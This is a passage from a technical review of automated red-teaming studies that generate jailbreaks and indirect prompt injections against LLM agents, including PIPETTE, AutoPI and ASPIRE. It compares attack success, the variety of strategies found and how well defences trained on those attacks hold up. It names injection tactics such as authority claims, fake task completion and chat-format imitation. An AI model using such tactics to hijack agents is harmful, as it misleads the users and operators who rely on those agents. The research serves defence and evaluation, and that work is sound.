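In another version, the agent could rewrite the whole program. Over the last 13 rounds, its attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, compared with 64% for the library version and 46% for a version that could adjust only numerical settings. All three versions attacked GPT-4.1, so the library version had not reached the limit of what would work on that model. Gautam and colleagues tested no other target, so the ranking might not hold elsewhere.

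### Choosing by past success, at random or with exploration

The clearest comparison of selection rules comes from the bank Capital One, where Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, worked with a fixed collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 short descriptions of jailbreak tactics. Each attempt pairs a request with a tactic, and an attacker model turns the pair into an attack. An earlier method called WildTeaming picks the pairs at random. The Capital One system instead trains a small neural network on the results so far. Before each attempt, it gives 500 randomly drawn pairs a score:

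score ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Here μ is the network's prediction of success and σ² is its uncertainty, which is larger for pairs unlike those already tried. The system draws a random score for each pair and uses the pair with the highest score, so it sometimes chooses an unfamiliar pair over one that resembles past successes. This works as an exploration bonus with an adjustable strength.

The researchers ran each rule for 10,000 attempts against Mistral-7B:

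| Selection rule | Successes | Distinct requests | Distinct tactics | Average similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,521 | 2,408 | 2,293 | 0.271 |
| Past success, strong exploration | 3,626 | 3,021 | 2,904 | 0.270 |
| Past success, weak exploration | 5,673 | 2,613 | 4,068 | 0.336 |

Strong exploration produced 44% more successes than random choice without making the attacks more alike. Weak exploration produced over twice as many successes as random choice and the most tactics, but the attacks became more similar. Average similarity under weak exploration was 0.258 in the first 500 successes, about the same as under strong exploration, but it had reached 0.337 by the sixth group of 500 and 0.417 by the end. A tester could therefore start with weak exploration and strengthen it once similarity begins to rise, although Zymet and colleagues did not try this.

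The attacks narrowed mainly in subject matter. Under weak exploration, the average similarity of the requests more than doubled, from 0.147 to 0.332, while about 480 of every 500 successes still used different tactics. The system blocks any pair that has succeeded, but with about 672 million possible pairs, a similar one is nearly always available.

But the number of distinct tactics overstates the number of strategies. The researchers grouped the successful tactics from the strong-exploration run against another target, Llama-3-70B, into nine families, and the four largest contained 89% of the tactics. Thousands of descriptions may therefore represent only a few strategies, such as fictional framing and role play.

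Past success is a more useful guide when successes are rare. Against Llama-3-70B, random choice succeeded on 8.8% of attempts, strong exploration on 15.5% and weak exploration on 45.0%. A weak-exploration network trained only on Mistral-7B still succeeded on 25.4%, so it carried over much of what it had learnt to the harder target.

Past successes can also serve as examples of what to avoid. *CART* (2026) gives its attacker short descriptions of recent and high-scoring attacks, then requires the next attack to differ in features such as persona, language, format or claimed authority. The attacker must also record what it changed. One component still uses past results to decide which risks and strategies to test, so the system can return to a weak area without repeating the same prompt. But translating an attack into another language may satisfy the rule without changing the strategy, so a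 reviewer has to check whether the recorded changes affect how the attack works.

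## PIPETTE and the larger attack collection that trained a weaker defence

Developers also retrain targets on the successful attacks that a search has stored, but a larger collection can train a weaker defence. He and colleagues found this in November 2026, in the paper that introduced PIPETTE, when they compared two attackers that write indirect prompt injections. One attacker broke more tasks and stored more successful attacks, yet agents retrained on its collection were usually easier to hijack than agents retrained on the smaller one. He and colleagues suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated a few strategies. They built a way to measure this repetition, and then a reward to prevent it.

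### Four comparisons on 40 tasks

The two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each trained for 250 steps against an undefended agent on 560 task pairs from the AgentDyn benchmark. Each pair combines a user's task with one the attacker wants done. He et al. kept every injection that worked during training, then trained fresh copies of the agent on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the agent learns to repeat the actions it took on the same task when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning (RL), it acts for itself and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without doing the attacker's.

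The test used 40 task pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, and three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, rewrite an injection up to about 250 times per task pair. Each attack's success rate (ASR) is the share of the 40 pairs it broke, and worst-case ASR is the highest of the three rates.

| Agent | Attacker | Training pairs broken | Attacks stored | Worst-case ASR after RL | Worst-case ASR after SFT |
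|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings and the stronger one with SFT on Qwen3-4B. Each pair is worth 2.5 percentage points, so PISmith's agent was behind by eight pairs, one pair and two pairs in the three settings, and ahead by one pair in the fourth. Only the eight-pair gap is large. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports it as 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If the 40 results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, by Fisher's exact test.

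The 40 pairs aren't independent, because they contain only 17 different attacker's tasks. All ten pairs from AgentDojo's Slack suite share one of these tasks, and seven of the ten travel pairs share another. An agent that happens to be weak against one shared task could therefore lose many pairs at once.

He and colleagues also chose pairs on which fixed attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B, because running both searches on all 420 available pairs could take 209,160 agent runs for each defence. They describe the result as a stress test, and it doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed on ordinary tasks. The selection suits Llama-3.1-8B less well. Before training, TAP broke that model on 7.5% of the pairs and the genetic search on 17.5%. After RL on either collection, its worst case was at least 25%. Unless ChatInject accounts for those worst cases, the training made the agent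 easier to hijack.

An agent can also resist hijacking because it has become less capable. On 97 tasks with no injection, the original Qwen3-4B completed 61.86%. It completed 60.82% after RL training on PISmith's attacks and 54.64% after RL training on RL-Hammer's. The more robust agent was therefore also the less capable one, which may explain part of the eight-pair gap. SFT reduced capability more, cutting Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 40.21% to about 16% with either collection. An agent that fails most of its own tasks may also be unable to carry out the attacker's.

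RL-Hammer and PISmith differ in more than the variety of their attacks. Both worked on four task pairs per step, but RL-Hammer wrote 32 injections for each pair and PISmith wrote 16. Over 250 steps, RL-Hammer made 32,000 attempts, of which 13% succeeded, and PISmith made 16,000, of which 45% succeeded. PISmith also gives successes extra weight in training when they are rare, up to five times the normal weight in an example from Yin and colleagues. The two collections could therefore differ in how difficult their attacks are or in the mix of tasks they target. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown low strategy coverage to be the only cause of the weaker defence.

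### Building a dictionary of strategies

To test their explanation, He and colleagues needed a way to compare attacks by strategy. They adapted a method from the jailbreak paper *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that breaks attacks into reusable parts.

First, a small language model reads each successful injection and writes one or more records. Each record gives a strategy a short name, quotes the words in the injection that carry it out, and explains how those words draw the agent away from the user's task. The explanation leaves out task-specific details, such as account numbers. An injection that pretends the user's task is finished and then presents the attacker's task as an item on a to-do list would get two records.

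Next, an encoder turns each explanation into a vector, scaled to length 1. The vectors for all N explanations form the columns of a matrix X. Many of them are near-duplicates or blends of one another, so the method looks for a much smaller set of building blocks, called primitives, from which it can approximately rebuild them all:

min over D and Γ: ½·‖X − DΓ‖² + α·‖Γ‖₁, with no column of D longer than 1

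The columns of D are the 32 primitives PIPETTE uses. Each column of Γ lists how much of each primitive goes into one explanation. The first term is half the total squared error of the rebuilt vectors. The second is α times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which penalizes the use of primitives so that each explanation ends up with only a few. The limit on length prevents the program from shrinking this penalty by making the primitives long and the weights tiny.

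Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with the "finished task" strategy at (1, 0) and the "to-do list" strategy at (0, 1). An explanation that blends them, at (0.7, 0.7), needs no primitive of its own, because adding 0.7 of each vector gives exactly that point. A method that assigned each attack to only one group would have to create a third group or misclassify the blend.

A primitive is still only a list of numbers, so the method finds the few records that best rebuild it and has a language model write a name and description from them. It then merges primitives whose descriptions are nearly the same.

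The dictionary can now show whether an unfamiliar injection uses familiar strategies. The program extracts the new injection's records and, for each explanation vector x, finds a small set of weights γ:

min over γ: ½·‖x − Dγ‖² + λ·‖γ‖₁

A larger language model then reads the descriptions of the five primitives with the largest weights and grades, from 1 to 5, how fully they explain the strategy. The Explainability Score (ES) rescales this grade:

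ES = (grade − 1)/4

If the injection has several records, their scores are averaged. An ES of 1 means the dictionary already accounts for the injection, and an ES of 0 means it accounts for little or none of it.

The grading is strict about partial matches. The grader lists the components of the new strategy, counts critical ones double, and calculates the share of the total that the dictionary matches. A share of 95% earns a 5, while 30% up to 75% earns a 2. The grade drops by one, to no less than 1, if any critical component is missing. If a strategy has two critical components and one minor one, and the dictionary lacks one of the critical ones, the match is 3 out of 5, or 60%, which earns a 2. The missing critical component lowers this to 1, so the ES is 0. An average ES of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the dictionary explains 60% of each attack.

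### Where coverage levelled off

For each attacker, He and colleagues built a dictionary for every 25 training steps, using all the successes found by that point. They scored all nine dictionaries on ChatInject's injections, which neither attacker had seen. If an attacker keeps discovering strategies that other attacks also use, its later dictionaries should explain ChatInject better than its early ones.

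The scores for RL-Hammer's dictionaries levelled off early, near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's scores stopped improving after the first two dictionaries and fell slightly in places. Both attackers kept finding successful injections, so this looks like novelty collapse. It is less direct evidence of prior saturation, because testing for that directly would require scoring each attacker's new injections against a dictionary of its own earlier ones.

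The downward drift is odd, because a collection that only grows can't lose a strategy. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies come to dominate the fit. As a rough calculation, suppose 7,000 records describe one strategy and five describe another. Ignoring the rare strategy adds at most 2.5 to the error term, or 0.5 per record. Reducing the squared error of each common record by just 0.001 lowers the error term by 3.5. With only 32 primitives to share out, the program can reduce the error more by describing small variations of the common strategy than by describing the rare one.

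A flat curve can therefore mean that an attacker found nothing new, or that it found new strategies too rarely for them to be assigned a primitive. The distinction matters more for measuring the target than for training, because even a rare success counts in measurement.

The scores also depend on language models for both extraction and grading, and He and colleagues haven't compared the models' grades with human grades. A primitive will seem to explain more attacks if the model words it more vaguely. ChatInject is a single family of attacks, so an attacker could discover strategies that ChatInject doesn't use and the attacker's curve would stay flat.

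### Rewarding what the dictionary can't explain

PIPETTE's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, uses the dictionary during training. Besides the usual reward for success, each injection d earns a coverage reward:

r_cov = S·(1 − ES(D, d))

S is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and D is the current dictionary. A successful injection earns nothing extra if the dictionary fully explains it, and 1 if the dictionary can't explain it. Without S, the attacker could earn the reward by writing nonsense, which no dictionary would explain.

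PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps during training because a fixed one would have the same weakness as Padmakumar and colleagues' fixed collection. The dictionary must also keep its old entries. If it were built only from recent attacks, it would omit earlier strategies, and the attacker could earn the reward again by cycling back through them.

At each rebuild, the program keeps all earlier records and adds new ones only from successful injections with an ES below 0.5. This filter excludes repeats, which could otherwise crowd rare strategies out of the 32 primitives. Between rebuilds, the attacker can still earn full reward by repeating a new strategy, but only for 25 steps, or 1,800 attempts.

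PIPETTE-Red calculates the advantage for each kind of reward separately and then combines the advantages, so the coverage reward still has an effect when every attack succeeds. Suppose all six injections for a task pair work, five with an ES of 0.75 and one with an ES of 0. The success reward is the same for all six, so its advantage is zero. The coverage rewards are 0.25 for the five and 1 for the sixth, which gives advantages of −0.45 and +2.24. PIPETTE-Red halves these because coverage has half the weight of success, but the sixth injection's unfamiliar strategy still becomes more likely.

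With this reward, the score on ChatInject eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B, far above the scores of both other attackers. The reward and the test rely on the same kind of model grading, so a flaw in the grading could affect both. But they measure different things, because the attacker earns the reward for injections that its dictionary can't explain, and nothing in training favours a dictionary that explains ChatInject. Better evidence comes from the agents trained on these attacks, because programs check whether an agent has been hijacked.

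### Better attacks or a better way of training

PIPETTE-Red broke 70.54% of the training pairs on Qwen3-4B and stored 8,299 injections. On Llama-3.1-8B it broke 41.07% and stored 2,112. He and colleagues then trained agents on these collections with RL and SFT, as before. Worst-case ASR on Qwen3-4B was 20.0% after RL and 2.5% after SFT. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 10.0% after RL and 5.0% after SFT. Each figure is the lowest for its setting, and the agents also completed more clean tasks than those trained by SFT on the other collections.

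Since the training methods were the same, the difference must come from the attacks, but the coverage reward may not be the cause. No ablation removes only that reward. PIPETTE-Red also uses PISmith's entropy bonus, and it worked on 12 task pairs per step instead of four. On Llama-3.1-8B, its collection includes attacks on about 230 pairs, compared with 141 for RL-Hammer and 153 for PISmith. An agent might become more robust simply by practising on more tasks.

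That explanation works less well for Qwen3-4B, where PISmith had broken about 385 pairs and PIPETTE-Red about 395. The collections are fairly close in size, yet worst-case ASR after RL was 47.5% with one and 20.0% with the other. This gap of 11 test pairs is the study's best evidence that the strategies in a collection matter, though PIPETTE-Red visited each task pair about three times as often as PISmith.

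The full PIPETTE system adds its own training method, PIPETTE-Blue. Before each action, the agent must reason about whether the latest data it read contains an instruction and whether every planned step serves the user's task. PIPETTE-Blue also rewards individual tokens. It calculates how likely each token would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection, and if it had been told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely in the first case earn a positive reward. This gives the agent more precise feedback than one score for a whole task.

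He and colleagues tested these parts on Qwen3-4B, always with PIPETTE-Red's attacks:

| Training | ASR under ChatInject | User's tasks completed under ChatInject | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| RL with a reward for the outcome only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks added | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the token reward added as well | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

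Ordinary RL on these attacks removed nearly all of the vulnerability to ChatInject. PIPETTE-Blue mainly helped by keeping the agent useful. The table doesn't show how much the checks and the token reward help against attackers that keep rewriting their injections. It also doesn't show how well an agent would do if it were trained with PIPETTE-Blue's method on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, which would show how far a better method can make up for narrow data.

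The complete system did well against the two searches on the same 40 pairs, including on larger models. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also train the agent.

| Agent | Defence | ASR under TAP | ASR under the genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
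| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None beyond its original training | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo pairs succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against PIPETTE's versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training reduced the share of users' tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed under TAP from 97.5% to 87.5%. The attacking model in both searches had only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might break more pairs. The comparison of the three attack collections covered only the two smallest agents, so the results on larger models show that the whole system works but not that varied attacks are the reason.

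### An agent trained on two templates

The same four researchers had reported a related result in June 2026. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of fixed attacks and injections written by RL-Hammer. The RL-Hammer injections had clustered on two templates. After training, the attack success rate on InjecAgent, a family of attacks not in the training set, had risen from 25.7% to 30.7%.

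Damianakis and Psounis cite this rise as evidence that adding narrow attacks weakens a defence, but it appears to be measured against an untrained agent, not one trained on the fixed attacks alone. The starting figure of 25.7% is also the undefended model's rate in the June paper's full results. Averaged over five unseen families, ASR fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training helped overall, even though it left the agent weaker against one family.

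Even that average improvement may mostly reflect the agent learning to resist the two templates on which RL-Hammer's injections had clustered, which are also two of the five "unseen" families. If training had reduced ASR to zero on those two and left IgnorePrev and ChatInject at their original rates, the average would be 20.4%, close to the reported 19.6%.

In the June paper, a better training method also achieved more with the same narrow attacks. When the agent learned to reason about whether its actions served the user's task, average ASR on the five families fell further, from 19.6% to 4.19%, and against a genetic search it fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. Reasoning made up for much of the narrowness of the training attacks when the agent faced fixed attacks, but for less of it when the attacker could adapt.

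A separate ablation in the June paper compared RL on fixed attacks with RL on attacks from a search that used a dictionary reward. RL on the search's attacks reduced average ASR from 26.0% to 4.19%, and ASR under the genetic search from 50.0% to 17.5%. The reasoning agent above had the same average ASR of 4.19%, and both agents completed 51.2% of users' tasks under attack. Two agents with different training are unlikely to match on both figures, so one of the rows may contain a copying error.

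He and colleagues also ran RL-Hammer's setup with and without the dictionary reward, the most direct test of that reward. They divided each run into five phases, trained a fresh agent on each phase's attacks, and tested it on ChatInject. From the first phase to the last, ASR rose from 20% to 25% without the reward but fell from 50% to 20% with it.

The trends fit the theory, but the final gap is only five points. The run with the reward also began 30 points worse, which suggests that results vary widely between trained agents. A few more runs of each kind would show whether the trends are real.

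### Evidence from other groups

A jailbreak study by a different team, *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), changed only the attacks used to train a Llama-3.1-8B defender. It measured attack success with StrongREJECT, which scores how convincing and specific a harmful answer is. Training on attacks that an RL attacker had discovered without any templates lowered the average score across five unseen attack methods by 43.2%. A defender trained on attacks from one fixed family failed to generalise to those five methods.

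They attribute the difference to the wider range of attacks. However, they rewarded their attacker only for effective attacks that kept to the original request, and attackers trained without a reward for variety tend to produce a narrower range of attacks. The attacker had also trained against the model that later became the defender, so its attacks may have been better suited to that model's weaknesses. On one of the two test sets, the defender remained weak against attacks translated into less common languages, with its score rising only from 0.040 to 0.115.

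Two other studies used GFlowNets, a training method that aims to produce attacks in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best ones. Lee, Hwang and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, found that models trained on such attacks resisted attackers trained by other RL methods. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) tested a more stable version of the method against the original. The new attacker had an ASR of 22.53% against a model trained on the old attacker's prompts, while the old attacker had an ASR of only 0.03% against a model trained on the new attacker's prompts. The new attacks evidently covered nearly everything the old ones could do, but the new attacker might have been stronger, which would produce the same gap even if its attacks were no more varied.

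*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, rewards coverage of a fixed list of attack types. It trains attacker and defender together and divides attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 risk categories and Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles. An attack's reward depends on how much it evens out the spread of stored attacks over the cells, relative to the best choice available at that moment. An attack in the emptiest cell earns the full reward, however many attacks are already stored.

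Yu and colleagues report that the defender became more robust to unfamiliar attacks. The defender also trained on old attacks to avoid forgetting them, so the improvement can't be credited to the coverage reward alone. The attacker assigns each of its own attacks to a cell, so it could label the same strategy many different ways. Rewarding the right format doesn't prevent this, but the researchers also audited the labels after training.

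Narrow training can also move a weakness elsewhere. Damianakis and Psounis describe a case at Anthropic, where training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted. They also point out that narrow training can look adequate for a while. SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on two simple types of attack, reportedly resisted stronger ones it hadn't seen, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor.

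The cleanest way to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity is to fix the number of training attacks and vary only how many skills they cover. Damianakis and Psounis cite a jailbreak study that did this and found that wider coverage improved robustness to unseen attacks. A similar test for prompt injection would need few new attacks, because He and colleagues could draw 4,000 injections from each of their three Qwen3-4B collections, match the samples by task, and train several agents on each sample.

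## AutoPI, ASPIRE and ranking attackers by the techniques they find

If varied attacks train a stronger defence, a developer needs to know which attacker produces the most variety. PIPETTE, PIMiner and Rainbow Teaming each measure variety on a different scale, so their scores can't be compared directly. In November 2026 Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI and three rival prompt-injection attackers on the same tasks and classified all the successful attacks using one published list of techniques. The attacker that succeeded on the most tasks used about two-thirds as many techniques as one that succeeded on half as many tasks.

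### One list for every attacker

The list is PIAtlas, a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis (2026) had published a month earlier in *SoK*. It classifies an injection by how its text is built, not by what the attacker wants or how the text reaches the agent. Each of its six classes covers one thing an attacker can change while keeping the request the same: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, or the form of the response. The classes divide into 34 techniques, such as authority claims, language switching and fiction, and AutoPI's copy divides these into 132 sub-techniques. An attack can have several labels.

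AutoPI uses the list to plan its search. For each scenario, which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, it first tries the seed, the standard injection that comes with the AgentDojo benchmark. A language model then writes one injection for each sub-technique and reworks each failure up to three times, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. The search stops at the first success or after 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

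The three rivals are PIMiner, with its strategy library; Climbing the Hill, which was trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets; and AutoDojo, which uses a language model to repeatedly improve an injection. All of them attacked Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, except that AutoDojo skipped the 560 scenarios in the hardest of the four suites, which it doesn't support. A program checked whether each attack had achieved its goal.

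| Attacker | Scenarios broken (ASR) | Techniques among the successes, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, sweep without reworking | 24.4% | 26 |
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (three suites) | 21 |
| AutoPI, reworking the seed only | 68.2% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |

Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks contained an authority claim, and 95% included an argument that the agent had an obligation. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes. The full AutoPI search also used some techniques more often than others, but none appeared in more than 72% of its successes.

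The attackers also run on different models, with 4 billion parameters in Climbing the Hill and 35 billion in AutoPI, so some of the difference in variety may come from the model and not the search. The two AutoPI searches from the introductory section avoid this problem because they share a model, a judge and a seed. With 529 attempts each, reworking the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios and the full search broke 42.9%, even though the full search found more techniques.

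The extra techniques broke few extra scenarios. Together the two searches broke 670, about 23 more than reworking the seed did alone. A developer who wanted to know how many scenarios were vulnerable would have lost little by skipping the sweep. The sweep's techniques would matter more after a repair that stopped the seed and its variants, but Damianakis and Psounis didn't retrain the target to test this.

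### The two columns use different budgets

Damianakis and Psounis limited every attacker to about 51 GPU-hours, the compute that the full AutoPI search had used on AgentDojo. Giving each attacker the same number of attempts would have been unfair, because one PIMiner attempt takes about 14.4 GPU-seconds and one AutoPI attempt about 0.6. The limit allowed 41 attempts per scenario for Climbing the Hill and 32 for PIMiner. The ASR column gives the results at that limit, except for AutoDojo, which used about three times as much compute.

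The technique counts come from longer runs, in which Climbing the Hill and PIMiner each had 100 attempts per scenario. Their ASRs in those runs were 87.4% and 65.4%, so Climbing the Hill's 84.1% ASR and its 21 techniques don't come from quite the same set of attacks. The difference in run length can't explain AutoPI's lead in techniques, since the longer runs gave the other two methods more compute than the full AutoPI search had.

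The number of attempts the equal-cost budget allows also depends on how training is counted. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training Climbing the Hill took about 78 GPU-hours, and they spread this over the roughly 99,000 attempts it made in their tests on Qwen3.6-35B. Only about 30 of those hours therefore count towards its 41 attempts per scenario on AgentDojo. Counting all 78 would have used up the budget before the first attack, while counting none would have allowed 100 attempts per scenario. Spreading the training hours makes sense for a developer who will reuse the attacker on many targets, but less so for one who needs it once.

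### Equal samples of successes

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. Damianakis and Psounis labelled only the first success in each broken scenario, but that still left 788 labelled successes for Climbing the Hill and 230 for AutoPI's sweep without reworking. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, because a larger sample usually contains more species. Gotelli and Colwell (2001), in *Quantifying biodiversity*, recommend rarefaction, which estimates how many species a smaller random subsample would contain.

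For attacks, let N be the number of successes, a_i the number that use technique i, and n the size of the smaller sample. C(x, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from x, and it is zero if n is larger than x. The chance that the sample misses technique i is C(N − a_i, n)/C(N, n), so the expected number of techniques is:

E[S_n] = Σ_i [1 − C(N − a_i, n)/C(N, n)]

Suppose an attacker has ten successes, seven with one technique and one each with three others. The full set contains four techniques. A random sample of four successes always includes the common technique, because only three successes use a different one. It includes any given rare technique with probability 1 − C(9, 4)/C(10, 4) = 1 − 126/210 = 0.4. The expected number of techniques in the sample is therefore 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2.

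Simply dividing techniques by successes would not give a fair comparison of attackers. Colwell and colleagues (2012) warn against such ratios because the number of species doesn't grow in proportion to the sample. In Climbing the Hill, the same attacker has one technique for every 38 successes in the full set but one for every six in samples of 98.

Damianakis and Psounis compared the attackers at 98 successes, the number the seed achieved, by averaging over thousands of random samples. They also compared them on a second benchmark, IPI Arena, where no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes across the 41 scenarios.

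| Attacker | AgentDojo, samples of 8 | AgentDojo, samples of 98 | AgentDojo, all successes | IPI Arena, samples of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 10.1 | 22.9 | 31 | 8.8 |
| PIMiner | 14.3 | 20.4 | 22 | 16.9 |
| Climbing the Hill | between the other two | 16.5 | 21 | 13.5 |

AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5 when they are compared at 98 successes, and PIMiner is ahead at eight successes. On AgentDojo, the full AutoPI search leads only from about 60 successes onward. Gotelli and Colwell point out that rarefaction curves can cross, so the ranking can depend on the sample size chosen. PIMiner's curve has nearly levelled off by 98 successes, with 20.4 of its 22 techniques, while AutoPI's is still rising. *On species richness and rarefaction* describes an alternative method that compares groups at equal sampling completeness instead of equal numbers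 of individuals. This would probably give AutoPI the larger sample and widen its lead.

The order reverses on IPI Arena. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to how many techniques each attack combines. Successful injections there average 5.2 technique labels for PIMiner and 1.6 for AutoPI. Gotelli and Colwell describe a close parallel in forests. Young forest has more trees per plot than old forest, so it can seem to have more species when researchers compare equal numbers of plots, but fewer when they compare equal numbers of trees.

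Eight AutoPI attacks contain about 13 technique labels in total, covering 8.8 distinct techniques. PIMiner would reach 13 labels in two or three attacks, and a rough calculation from the average overlap between its attacks suggests these would cover about nine distinct techniques, almost the same as AutoPI. PIMiner's advantage on IPI Arena therefore seems to come mainly from putting more techniques into each attack.

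An attacker may not deserve credit for every technique in a successful attack. An attack that combines an authority claim, a deadline and three other techniques may work because of the authority claim alone, yet all five count as covered. Deleting the techniques one at a time would show which ones matter. AutoPI's injections have less room for techniques that contribute nothing, since its median successful sweep injection on AgentDojo has 31 words, compared with 112 for PIMiner and 219 for Climbing the Hill.

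### Searching and scoring with the same list

AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes an attack for every entry on a list and is then scored by how many of those entries have a successful attack. Damianakis and Psounis recognised this circularity and checked for it in several ways.

AutoPI was credited with the techniques its attacks contained rather than the ones it had requested. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text in three separate calls, without being told which attacker had written it or which technique it was meant to use, and a label counted if at least two calls agreed. Of the 132 scenarios that the sweep broke without the seed or any reworking, 78% had a successful injection that used the technique AutoPI had requested. But the labelling calls used the same list of technique definitions as AutoPI's attack writer. AutoPI's attacks were therefore written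 to match the list, while a rival could get no credit for a technique that wasn't on it.

The labelling also lost more of the rivals' attacks, because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of the calls. On AgentDojo, this left 62 of PIMiner's broken scenarios (about 10%) and 41 of Climbing the Hill's (about 5%) without labels. No other run lost more than three. The labelling may therefore have missed one or two rare techniques, too few to close a gap of nine.

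The second check used embedding distance, which needs no taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis masked the goal in each attack and compared samples of 98 attacks using two encoders. With their main encoder, the full AutoPI search scored slightly higher than PIMiner, 0.47 to 0.45, and the Vendi scores were equal at 9.7. With the other encoder, PIMiner scored 0.53 and AutoPI scored between 0.48 and 0.50.

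The main encoder is less independent of the PIAtlas taxonomy than the other encoder is. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis had tested how well clusters of embeddings matched the PIAtlas labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The main encoder, with an instruction to represent how a text is built, scored 0.51, and the other scored 0.26. The measure's designers chose it for its agreement with the taxonomy, so it can do little to confirm a result based on that taxonomy.

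AutoPI leads with both encoders on the scenarios that the seed can't break. Limiting the comparison to these scenarios is reasonable because AutoPI always tries the seed first, so its successes on the other 98 are all copies of the seed.

Their last check was the average Jaccard distance between the technique sets of two successes, which is one minus the share of techniques they have in common:

J(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|

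The measure was 0.75 for the full AutoPI search, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. It can't test the taxonomy because it uses the taxonomy's own labels. Damianakis and Psounis also note that attacks with fewer labels overlap less anyway.

A better test of circularity would be to score every attacker on a second taxonomy that none of them had used in their search, much as Song and colleagues did for jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis leave other taxonomies to future work.

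### Rankings based on six successes

Against a more robust target, Claude Haiku 5.5, the comparison is based on very few successful attacks. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's ASR was 20% to 50% higher than the other methods' and its coverage of the six classes was 25% to 400% higher. On 97 scenarios, the full AutoPI search broke six, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each, so the 20% is a difference of one scenario. On the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo could run, AutoPI broke six and AutoDojo broke four.

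The seed broke four of AutoPI's six scenarios. It covers three classes and five techniques on its own, and two further injections added the other two classes and four techniques in AutoPI's total. AutoDojo's four successes all used the same text, a plain statement of the goal, so it covered only one class. Damianakis and Psounis were stricter here and counted a label only if all three calls returned it. The results show that Haiku 5.5 is hard to attack, but even with stricter labels, there are too few successful attacks to show which attacker is more varied against it.

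### ASPIRE's 24 and 81 vulnerabilities

In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), a Google-led team different from PIPETTE's, found a similar conflict between success and variety inside one system. Their attacker first maps an agent's tools and the places where hostile text could reach it. Each test then combines a harmful consequence (such as an unauthorised email), an injection method (a false action item) and an environment (a calendar). One language model, the explore expert, looks for untried consequences and routes. Another, the exploit expert, repairs near misses and extends confirmed attacks. Each combination counts as one unique vulnerability once a test of it succeeds.

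| Search | Tests that succeeded (ASR) | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit expert only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore expert only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only search had a higher ASR than the explore-only search but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. ASR here is the share of executed tests that succeed, so it isn't comparable with AutoPI's figure, which is a share of scenarios.

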